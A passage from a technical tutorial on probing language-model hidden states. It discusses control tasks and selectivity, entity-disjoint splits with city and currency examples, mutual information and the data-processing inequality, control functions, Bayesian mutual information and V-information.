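The most direct control task for facts, giving each city a random region, doesn't work with an entity-disjoint split, where no city appears in both the training and the test set. The random labels of the test cities are independent of everything the probe saw in training, so its expected accuracy is 25% however expressive it is. If a linear probe scores 80% on the real regions and an MLP scores 85%, their selectivities are 55 and 60 points, so selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy.

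Barez and colleagues recommend that all probing studies report a control task, which they describe as assigning random labels to inputs. They take high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. This advice suits tasks in which the same words occur in training and test data. For facts with an entity-disjoint split, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. A probe that derives the region from each city's country would also be highly selective.

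Random city labels are still useful for checking the split. If some cities are in both the training and test sets, a probe that memorises will score above chance (25%) on the random labels. With 256 test cities, the standard error of a chance score is 2.7 points, so a score of 35% would be a clear sign of a leak.

### Random labels for countries

Even with an entity-disjoint split, a probe can memorise a label for each country. Currency is a clear case because it depends almost entirely on the country. If a probe can decode from Lyon's hidden state that the city is in France, it can predict the euro using the label it learned from other French cities.

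A control for this has to assign random labels to countries instead of cities. Suppose a subset of the data covers 20 countries with 16 cities each, and five countries use each of four currencies: the euro, the US dollar, the West African CFA franc and the Central African CFA franc. The experimenter puts eight cities from each country in the training set and eight in the test set. For the control, she shuffles the currencies among the countries, keeping five countries per currency, so every city in France might get the US dollar and every city in Senegal the euro. She then trains the same kind of probe on the shuffled labels and tests it on the unseen cities.

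The result depends on what the hidden states contain. The table gives an ideal probe's expected accuracy in three simplified cases. The last column is for a further test, in which the experimenter holds out one country per currency from training and tests the probe on those countries' cities.

| Hidden states contain | Real currency, new cities | Shuffled by country, new cities | Real currency, new countries |
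|---|---|---|---|
| The country only | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| The currency only | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | Up to 100% |

If the probe learns the shuffled currencies as well as the real ones, it may have learned only a map from country to currency, as in the first row. But the third row has the same two scores, so the control can't rule out that the model also encodes currency. It shows only that accuracy on new cities isn't evidence that the model encodes currency.

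If the hidden states contain only the currency, the probe can't tell the five euro countries apart, so it does best by giving all five the most common label they received in the shuffle. This is right for 2.31 of the five countries on average, which gives the 46% in the second row. A group-level control can therefore score well above chance even when the model encodes exactly the attribute the experimenter cares about, so the selectivity of 54 points doesn't mean that the model contributed only 54 points of the accuracy.

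Restricting the probe to linear functions doesn't solve the problem, because 20 countries are very few points in 4,096 dimensions. If the cities of each country cluster closely around a country average, and the 20 averages are in general position, Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe can assign any currency to any country.

The control is also useless when every country has its own currency. Shuffling then only renames the classes, so the probe's task is as hard as before. Selectivity will be close to zero whatever the model encodes, because "uses the yen" and "is in Japan" apply to the same cities. Group-level controls need attributes for which several groups share a value.

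A simple lookup table would fail the test on new countries, but a probe could pass by using location, since countries that share a currency are often neighbours. A probe trained on Senegal, Mali, Benin and Togo could assign the right currency to Niger even if the hidden states contained only rough geographical location. East Timor would be a better test because it uses the US dollar and lies far from the other countries in the dataset that do.

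### Controls by position in a chain of thought

The nearest published equivalent of a country-level control comes from work on reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They copied a hidden state from the reasoning into a second run of the same model, prompted to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state alone whether the model would answer correctly after the copy.

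Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the states from each question together when they divided the data, so no test question appeared in the probe's training data. But states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating a state's position in the text and predicting the success rate for that position, just as a probe could identify a country and predict its currency.

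Their first control gives all states at the same position one random label, keeping the overall success rate unchanged. It corresponds to giving each country a random currency. Their second control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. Every position thus retains its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on anything else in the hidden state. The averages over the 25 tasks, measured by AUROC (for which chance is 0.5), were:

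| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second control tests the suspected shortcut better than the first because it measures how much a probe gains from the actual relation between position and success. The first measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about positions, whether or not this would help on the real task. The gain in the second control was small, and the real probe beat that control on every task in both models, although on Causal Judgement in Qwen the real AUROC was only 0.524 and the margin was 0.042.

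Shuffling labels within each country would change nothing for currency, because all cities in a country have the same label. It would work for an attribute that varies within countries, such as whether a city has a seaport. Ports are common in the Netherlands and absent from Mali, so a probe could predict this attribute fairly well from the country alone. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could use only the country. If a probe trained on the real labels does much better, the hidden states must contain something that separates ports from inland cities in the same country.

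### Shuffled labels, untrained models and names alone

Three other baselines are common, and each replaces a different part of the experiment. The simplest is to shuffle the real labels across the whole dataset, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. The results show how accurate a probe can be by chance, which matters when the test set is small.

If cities in the same country tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, 160 test cities from 20 countries provide much less independent evidence than 160 unrelated cities would. Shuffling labels city by city then underestimates how often a probe would score as well by chance, so shuffling whole countries is safer. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced a similar problem when they tested whether a probe trained on one task worked better on other tasks of the same reasoning type than on tasks of different types. In Llama, the average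 AUROC was 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types. Since each task appeared in many train-test pairs, they shuffled the types among whole tasks rather than individual pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

Another baseline replaces the language model with an untrained one with the same architecture but random weights. Its weights contain no information about where cities are, but its activations still reflect which tokens are in a name, because even random weights turn different tokens into different vectors. A probe can use that to learn that cities with "San" in their names are often in the Americas.

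Untrained models can be surprisingly hard to beat. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A one-layer MLP tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from this network's states and 97.0% from those of ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, that layer would seem to have added nothing. For named entities, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a much larger difference. They trained probes on GPT-2 to label a phrase as a person, an organisation, a date or another type of entity:

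| Probe | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.81% | 29.81% |
| MLP | 88.43% | 35.87% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 15.91%. The baselines differ in both task and how much training they remove. Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all the weights. A study that reports an "untrained" baseline therefore needs to specify which parts of the model were random.

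*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes on hidden states with classifiers that see only the text. Both sort user requests into eight classes, according to whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing and whether it changes anything in the world. Chance is 12.5%. The best text classifier, which counts words and short strings of letters, reached 85.98%, while the probes reached between 92.50% and 94.78% on four language models. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore be achieved from the wording alone.

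They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the answer is a number given in the request itself. The text classifiers' accuracy fell to 35.91–38.64%, and the probes' to 58.18–62.27%. The wider gap is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than surface cues. The probes' drop of about 30 points suggests that they relied on such cues too, although the new requests may also have been harder for other reasons.

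For cities, the equivalent is a classifier trained on strings of letters from the names, which measures how well endings such as "-abad" predict a region. It is also easy to build a test set of cities with misleading names, such as San Fernando in the Philippines. E5, a model that turns sentences into vectors and one of the baselines Choo and colleagues used, would be a poor choice here because it was trained on large amounts of text and probably encodes some information about where cities are. It is a fair baseline for what another model encodes, but it doesn't isolate how much can be predicted from spelling alone.

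The gain over a name-only classifier can also be hard to interpret. If the classifier scores 45% and the probe 80%, the probe may be using stored knowledge for every city, or spelling for some and stored knowledge for the rest. A stricter comparison gives both classifiers the name and only one the hidden state. This is the idea behind conditioning on a baseline in V-information, which measures how much a limited predictor can infer from its input.

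### When the control depends on the model

Control tasks rest on the assumption that random labels test the probe alone, since no model can have learned them. Li and colleagues found a result that is hard to square with this. Instead of training a separate probe, they had GPT-2 itself produce the label. They appended the word in question to the sentence and trained a prefix, a set of extra vectors placed before the text, to steer the model towards the task. They left GPT-2's own weights unchanged. They compared this method with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task with a random tag for each word:

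| Method | Model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| MLP probe | Trained | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Untrained | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| MLP probe | Untrained | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Untrained | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

Prompting was the least selective of the three methods on the trained model, but it looks like the best of them when judged by the untrained model. On that model it barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, which led Li and colleagues to conclude that prompting learns very little by itself.

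Li and colleagues' explanation is that accuracy on a control task also depends on the representation. Giving GPT-2 random weights lowered accuracy on random tags for all three methods, by 67 points for prompting and 13 for the linear probe. A method has to identify each word to memorise its tag, and training GPT-2 evidently makes words easier to identify from its representations. A clearer representation of the input can therefore lower a probe's selectivity.

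Hewitt and Liang's results fit this. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2% in ELMo's first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% in the second. The probe type and settings were the same, so the difference must come from the layers. Hewitt and Liang argued that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, and used this to explain why the first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity.

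The objection therefore rules out using selectivity to measure how much a probe learned by itself, at least when comparing different models or layers. It is weaker when two probes read the same hidden states, because any difference in their accuracy on the random labels must then come from the probes and their training. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of the linear probe with the MLP on ELMo's first layer therefore still holds. The same comparison in Li and colleagues' table is harder to interpret, because their linear probe read only the last layer and their MLP read a learned mixture of all layers.

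It is also doubtful that prompting learns little by itself. The trained prefix acts on GPT-2's whole computation, so it can use the model's existing abilities. The method fails with random weights because there are no abilities to use, but with trained weights it memorised arbitrary tags well enough to get almost three quarters of the words right. A low score on an untrained model therefore shows that the method needs a trained one, but not how much the method learns when it has one. Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that the prefix is more entangled with the model than an external probe would be.

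### Whether accuracy can be divided

Selectivity can't be read as the language model's share of a probe's accuracy, because it can be negative and a share can't. On the task of linking words to the words they depend on, Hewitt and Liang's one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The control was easier because each word had one of only three fixed behaviours: it attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

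A better control task wouldn't solve the problem, because the contributions of the model and the probe aren't additive. In the XOR case, where the attribute is whether two features differ, an MLP probe gets 100%. Without the hidden state, it can only guess and gets 50%. A linear probe trained in the usual way also gets 50%. Removing either the features or the nonlinear step therefore removes the whole 50-point gain. One could credit the model and the probe with 25 points each, but only by convention, because the experiment doesn't measure separate contributions.

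The same is true of currency. When the model's hidden states contain only the country, the probe has to read the country from them and learn from the labels which currency that country uses, and it can only guess if it lacks either piece of information.

An experimenter can measure how accuracy changes when she replaces one part of the experiment and leaves the rest alone. Shuffling currencies among countries shows how well the probe can learn an arbitrary map from country to label. Resetting the model's weights shows how much accuracy depends on the model's training, and a name-only classifier shows how much is possible from spelling. These differences needn't add up to the probe's accuracy, and changing the probe family can alter all of them. Later methods include control functions, which compare the hidden state with a simpler representation of the same input, and codelengths, which replace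 accuracy on a control task with a number of bits.

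## Mutual information and its limits

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a city's region before anyone looks at a hidden state. Mutual information measures how much the hidden state reduces that uncertainty for an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows the exact joint distribution of regions and hidden states. Its definition doesn't involve a probe, so it appeals to anyone who wants to measure the hidden state alone.

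### The definition and a lower bound

Let Y be the region of a randomly chosen city and R its hidden state at some layer (H already stands for entropy). Their mutual information is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about a city's region that remains once the hidden state is known. It is the entropy of the region among cities with the same hidden state, averaged over hidden states. If a layer kept only whether each city lies in the Americas, a quarter of the cities would share one hidden state, with no uncertainty left. The rest would share another, with three equally likely regions and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

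For real hidden states, nobody can compute H(Y | R) directly without knowing the true probabilities p(y | r). A probe supplies its own probabilities q(y | r). Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), averaging over cities gives

CE = H(Y | R) + KL

where CE is the probe's expected cross-entropy and KL is the average of log₂(p/q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the number of bits the probe wastes by using q instead of p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so CE can't be smaller than H(Y | R), and

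I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − CE

For the three probes with 75% accuracy in the first section, the bounds are 0.78, 0.31 and −0.49 bits. If all three read the same hidden states, all three bounds are correct, but only the highest is useful. The last adds no information, because mutual information can't be negative.

### The argument for the best probe

Many researchers preferred simple probes when Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues wrote *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued for the opposite policy:

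1. The purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation contains about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of this.
2. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound.
3. An experimenter should therefore use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task. A perfect probe's probabilities equal p(y | r), which requires learning everything about how labels depend on hidden states, so learning the task is the same as reading the information. Hewitt and Liang took their MLP's errors on "Systems" as a sign that the probe had learned part of the task, but Pimentel and colleagues saw them as a reason to train a better probe.

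The third step follows from the first two. It doesn't always lead to a large probe, because on limited data a small one may have the lowest held-out cross-entropy. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

The first premise is doubtful. In the example of the 20 countries and four currencies, suppose the hidden states contain only the country. Because the country determines the currency, the mutual information between currency and hidden state is the full 2 bits, the same as if the model had stored the currency itself. Mutual information can therefore tell us whether an unlimited reader could work out the currency, but not whether the model has done so.

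### Why every network gets 2 bits

The trouble is worse for facts, because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), states it for three variables. If Z is independent of Y once X is known, then Z carries no more information about Y than X does. The proof expands the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two ways:

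I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The second term on the left is zero by assumption and the last term can't be negative, so I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z).

Here X is the city's name and Z its hidden state. A model with fixed weights computes the hidden state from the name, so the hidden state can't carry more information about the region than the name does. The weights are the same for every city, so they count as part of the function and not as information about any one city. A trained model's weights do store facts about Nairobi that its seven letters don't reveal, but the ideal reader already knows which region goes with every name.

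If every name belongs to only one city, the name leaves no uncertainty and carries all 2 bits. Shared names make little difference. If the only shared name is Tripoli, which is a city in both Libya and Lebanon, names leave an average of 2/1,024 ≈ 0.002 bits of uncertainty.

If the network gives different names different hidden states, the ideal reader can work back from the hidden state to the name. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction, and the hidden state carries exactly 2 bits. This reasoning doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights also gives 2 bits, and so does a table that assigns each city a random vector. Even if the experimenter shuffles the regions among the cities, the hidden states carry 2 bits about the shuffled labels.

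Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned where cities are from one that has learned nothing. It also can't be used to compare layers. At the last token of a name, it can increase when attention first brings in the earlier tokens, but it can't increase further once the hidden state identifies the name.

This all depends on the network keeping names distinct. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that it does, arguing that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector because there are uncountably many possible vectors and only countably many sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for transformers that generate text from left to right, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights.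 Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some weights always separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one, and the proof shows that ordinary gradient descent preserves this.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared all of the about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits, although the hardest pairs came closer together with longer texts and coarser rounding. This narrowing is a minor concern here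 because city names are short.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing", which is correct for information about the input text. They recovered all 100 of their 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produced the observed state. But a reader who recovers the word "Nairobi" still has to look up where the city is. They also describe the result as a sound foundation for probing, though for facts it has nearly the opposite effect, because it fixes the value of the mutual information before the experiment starts. By this theorem, the trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 that Li and colleagues probed for entity types should carry the same information, yet the probes were far more accurate on the trained one.

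The same problem arises with any question that has a single answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a mathematical problem already determines its solution, so whether training adds information about the solution may be the wrong question. Training can still change how easily a model uses that information.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, under their definition, a perfect probe would teach us about language but not about the representation. For cities, it would teach us about geography. They urged researchers to study ease of extraction instead, which is close to what accessibility means here, but they didn't propose a way to measure it.

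### Control functions and gain

They did propose a baseline. A control function c turns the hidden state into something simpler, and by the data-processing inequality c(R) can't carry more information than R. The difference is the gain:

G = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

The gain is the information the hidden state R adds beyond c(R). To estimate it, the experimenter trains one probe on c(R) and another on R, then subtracts the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's.

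Pimentel and colleagues used controls that keep the word and discard the rest of the sentence. One replaced the hidden state with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word wherever it occurs and comes from training on a large body of text. Another used a one-hot vector, which only marks the word's place in a vocabulary list. They compared these with a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, in eleven languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, where the probe names the grammatical relation between two linked words. Some of the cross-entropies, in bits, were:

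| Task and language | Label entropy | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Dependency, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Dependency, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 |

On parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages, with a maximum of 0.27 bits in Korean. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, which makes tagging a poor test of what a model gets from context. On dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language and largest in English, at 0.55 bits. Their statement that BERT contains at most 12% more information than the control expresses this English gain as a share of the label entropy.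 BERT's 4.03 bits are about 16% more than the 3.48 bits that the fastText probe extracted.

The estimated gain in Turkish tagging was −0.13 bits, but a true gain can't be negative. Each probe's cross-entropy gives a valid bound on one mutual information, but the difference between two such bounds isn't a bound on the gain. It is too high if the control's bound is looser and too low if BERT's is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to this error, so the count of five languages reflects what their probes could extract from the available data, not how much information BERT contains.

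The one-hot results show how large the errors can be. One-hot and fastText vectors both identify the word, so they carry the same information about its part of speech. But their cross-entropies in English differ by 0.25 bits, more than BERT's estimated gain over fastText. If a word never occurred in training, its one-hot vector gives the probe no basis for predicting its part of speech, while its fastText vector may resemble those of words that did occur.

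With an entity-disjoint split, none of the test cities appear in the training data, so a one-hot control would have a cross-entropy of about 2 bits. The estimated gain would then equal the earlier lower bound, but the true gain over the name is zero for any network because the name already contains all the information.

The true gain can be the same for trained and untrained networks even with a control that seems more promising, such as keeping only the country when the attribute is having a seaport. If half the cities in every country have a seaport, the country carries no information about whether a city has one, and the name carries 1 bit. The true gain is then 1 bit for every network that keeps names distinct, trained or not. The estimated gain would probably be higher for the trained network, because its probe would make smaller errors on new cities.

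### Splitting the probe's loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the same equation:

CE = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL

A probe can have a low loss because the hidden states carry a lot of information or because the probe's error is small. Suppose the loss is 0.5 bits at two layers. One layer might carry 1.5 bits and have a perfect probe, while the other carries 2 bits and has a probe whose error adds 0.5 bits to the loss. The difference in loss between two layers therefore measures their difference in mutual information only if the probes' errors are equal.

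Zhu and Rudzicz equate a small KL with the case where "the probe learns the task", which isn't quite Hewitt and Liang's worry. A small KL means the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones, and Pimentel and colleagues wanted this from a good probe. The decomposition also doesn't distinguish hidden states that contain the country from those that contain the currency, since both have the same mutual information with currency.

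For the cities, H(Y) and I(Y; R) are both 2 bits, so they cancel and CE = KL. The probe's entire loss is then probe error. Any difference in loss between layers, or between a trained and an untrained network, is therefore a difference in KL, which counts as measurement error in the theory.

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent if the randomisation is perfect. They replace accuracy with cross-entropy in the control task and apply the decomposition to both sets of labels. With Y′ for the random labels and KL′ for the probe's error on them, and leaving out a constant, subtracting gives

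CE′ − CE = I(Y; R) − I(Y′; R) + KL′ − KL

They assume that the random labels are independent of the hidden states, so I(Y′; R) is zero. The difference in loss then estimates I(Y; R) with an error of KL′ − KL, and the error in the estimated gain has the same form.

But Hewitt and Liang's random labels are not independent of the hidden states. Each word keeps its label, so a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the label. If the experimenter shuffles regions among cities, both information terms are 2 bits, so they cancel and leave only KL′ − KL, the extra bits that the probe loses on shuffled regions.

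The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain are equivalent is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes under more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this agreement high because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, but those correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18, which is a very low standard. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a widely used review, reports that the two criteria are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", but neither claim is well supported for the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang actually used.

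### A reader with beliefs and limited data

Mutual information comes out the same for every network because its reader knows the true probabilities from the start. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replaced this reader with one who has to learn. The new reader starts with a prior, a distribution over possible probe weights, and updates it on N labelled examples, written d. Bayesian mutual information is

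I_θ(R → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | R, d)

Both terms are cross-entropies, averaged over the true distribution. The first is the reader's loss when predicting the region without the hidden state, and the second is its loss with the hidden state. If the hidden state doesn't affect the reader's predictions before training, the measure starts at zero.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can be negative. The following example adapts one from Pimentel and Cotterell to the cities. Suppose each city comes with an irrelevant number from 1 to 4, and the reader wrongly expects it to match the region, giving the matching region a probability of 2/5 and each other region 1/5. The average loss is then 0.25 × 1.32 + 0.75 × 2.32 = 2.07 bits, compared with 2 bits without the number, so the information gained is −0.07 bits.

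The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for Bayesian mutual information either, so this measure, unlike Shannon mutual information, can increase when a network's processing makes information more available. Suppose a table assigns a random vector to each of 1,024 cities, and the reader has seen the regions of 512 of them. The reader can memorise those but must guess the rest, so the Bayesian mutual information is 1 bit averaged over all the cities and zero on the unseen ones. If a trained model's hidden states separate the regions along a few directions, the same reader could get close to 2 bits on unseen cities too.

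Pimentel and Cotterell measured this for parts of speech and dependency labels in four languages, with up to 50 training set sizes, from one example to the full dataset. For random word vectors, the measured information rose slowly with more data, but on English parts of speech it eventually came close to that of fastText. This is expected if the two carry the same mutual information and differ in how much data a probe needs to use it. In English, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave the most information once there was enough data. On dependency labels with very few examples, the measured information was negative for BERT and similar models but positive for fastText. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to probes with weak priors overfitting when the vectors have many dimensions.

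This measure depends on the reader. With unlimited data, it converges to ordinary mutual information if the true probabilities are among those the reader considers possible, and otherwise to V-information, which restricts the reader to a fixed probe family. With limited data, the result depends on the reader's prior and the amount of data, N. There is no correct choice of either, and the ranking of two layers can reverse as N grows.

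Pimentel and Cotterell also had to approximate the reader. A true Bayesian would average predictions over all plausible weights, which is intractable for an MLP, so they used only the most probable weights. In practice, this means training an ordinary probe with weight decay. Averaging usually makes predictions less confident, so some of the negative values may come from the approximation rather than the hidden states.

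Accounting for finite data doesn't show whether the model has stored the currency either. If the hidden states clearly separate the 20 countries, a few labelled cities from each are enough to bring the Bayesian mutual information close to 2 bits, even if the model has not stored the currency.

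## V-information: what a limited reader can predict

Mutual information between region and hidden state is 2 bits for every network that keeps city names distinct, because its definition puts no limit on what the reader can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also measures how much uncertainty a reader loses, but restricts the reader to a chosen set of predictors, V. The paper calls this measure predictive V-information.

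### The best predictor in a family

V is what earlier sections called a probe family, such as all linear probes. Xu and colleagues call it a predictive family. Each member f turns a hidden state r into probabilities for the values of the attribute. It also has an answer for when there is no hidden state to read, written f[∅]. The definitions are

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](y)]

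I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where E is the average over the true distribution of cities and inf is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The first quantity, the V-entropy, is the loss of the best predictor without the hidden state. The second is the loss of the best predictor with it, and V-information is the difference. The arrow is there because the measure is not symmetric. A linear probe may predict the region well from the hidden state, but nobody could predict thousands of components from the region.

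A predictive family must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a member of the family can output a probability distribution for one input, some member must output that same distribution for every input. The reader can then always ignore the hidden state. A linear probe does this by setting its weights to zero and using only its bias terms.

Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative. Suppose half the cities lie in one region, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of the other two, so the entropy is 1.75 bits, and suppose the hidden states average zero and are independent of the region. A linear probe without constant terms can do no better than zero weights, which give each region a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. If the reader without a hidden state could use the correct shares, its loss would be 1.75 bits, and the V-information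 would be 1.75 − 2 = −0.25 bits. Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when the hidden state is independent of the attribute.

Enlarging the family can't raise either entropy. If both the original and enlarged families can reproduce the overall label shares, as linear and MLP probes with constants can, the enlarged one therefore has at least as much V-information. For the same reason, the V-information of such a family can't exceed the mutual information.

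In the city dataset the regions have equal shares, so H_V(Y) is 2 bits. Suppose linear probes trained on 512 cities have a held-out loss of 0.2 bits at layer A and 0.1 bits at layer B. The estimates of linear V-information are then

Layer A: 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits

Layer B: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 bits

The arithmetic is the same as for the lower bound on mutual information, but the losses mean something different. Both layers carry 2 bits of mutual information, so by that measure the losses are entirely probe error. Under V-information, any loss that even the best linear probe would have is a property of the layer.

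### Information that computation creates

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with messages encrypted using RSA, a standard scheme. Someone who intercepts the messages and knows the public key but not the private one could recover the plain text with unlimited computation, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But if V contains only ordinary text classifiers, decryption may increase the V-information about the topic from almost none to a lot.

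A language model's layers can do something similar. In the XOR case, the attribute is whether two features differ. If a later layer adds their product as a third component, linear V-information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because a transformation only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it, but V-information doesn't obey a corresponding rule.

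One of Xu and colleagues' experiments has the same structure as the problem with city names. They generated videos of two digits moving according to fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and a method based on mutual information could not recover the order of the frames. When they restricted V to a particular neural network architecture, V-information depended on how far apart two frames were, and their method could recover the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart. At longer distances the estimates were irregular, which they attribute to overfitting.

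### Mutual information and R-squared as special cases

If V contains every possible function, the best predictor outputs the true probabilities and V-information equals mutual information. One restricted choice of V gives R-squared, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. R-squared is useful for numerical attributes such as a person's birth year.

For a birth year y, let each predictor output a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a fixed variance of 1/2. Its centre is a linear function of the hidden state plus a constant or, without the hidden state, just a constant. With natural logarithms, the loss for centre μ is

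−log f(y) = (y − μ)² + ½ log π

The second term is the same for every predictor, so minimising the loss means minimising the squared error. The best constant is the average birth year, which leaves the variance of Y as the error. The best linear function leaves the regression's mean squared error, MSE. Therefore

I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − MSE = R² × Var(Y)

(The R in R² is the usual name of the statistic and has nothing to do with the hidden state.)

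Suppose the birth years in a dataset have a standard deviation of 50 years, or a variance of 2,500, and the regression has a mean squared error of 500. R-squared is 1 − 500/2,500 = 0.8, and the V-information is 2,000 nats. Measuring the birth dates in decades would reduce the V-information to 20 nats and leave R-squared unchanged. V-information depends on the unit because the family fixes the variance of each predicted distribution at 1/2 in any unit, so R-squared is the better number to report.

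Letting the predictors choose their variance also solves the problem. The best choice is 2,500 without the hidden state and 500 with it, and the V-information becomes

½ log₂(Var(Y)/MSE) = −½ log₂(1 − R²) = ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits

in any unit. Both families use the same linear regression to predict the year. They differ only in how they express uncertainty, which is enough to turn 2,000 nats into 1.16 bits.

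### Zero bits at 75% accuracy

A linear classifier can get three of the four XOR combinations right, yet linear V-information is zero, because the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy has zero weights and gives each label probability 1/2 regardless of the input.

Let m be a probe's score in favour of the correct answer, positive if the probe is right and negative if it is wrong. The loss is log₂(1 + exp(−m)). For any linear probe, the scores of the two "different" combinations and those of the two "same" combinations have equal sums, so the four values of m add up to zero. The loss is a convex function of m, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average m:

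average loss ≥ log₂(1 + exp(0)) = 1 bit

Zero weights achieve this limit. The conditional V-entropy is therefore 1 bit, the same as the entropy of the attribute, so the V-information is 0.

Shrinking all the weights of the classifier with 75% accuracy by the same factor doesn't change its accuracy and lowers its loss towards 1 bit, but never below it.

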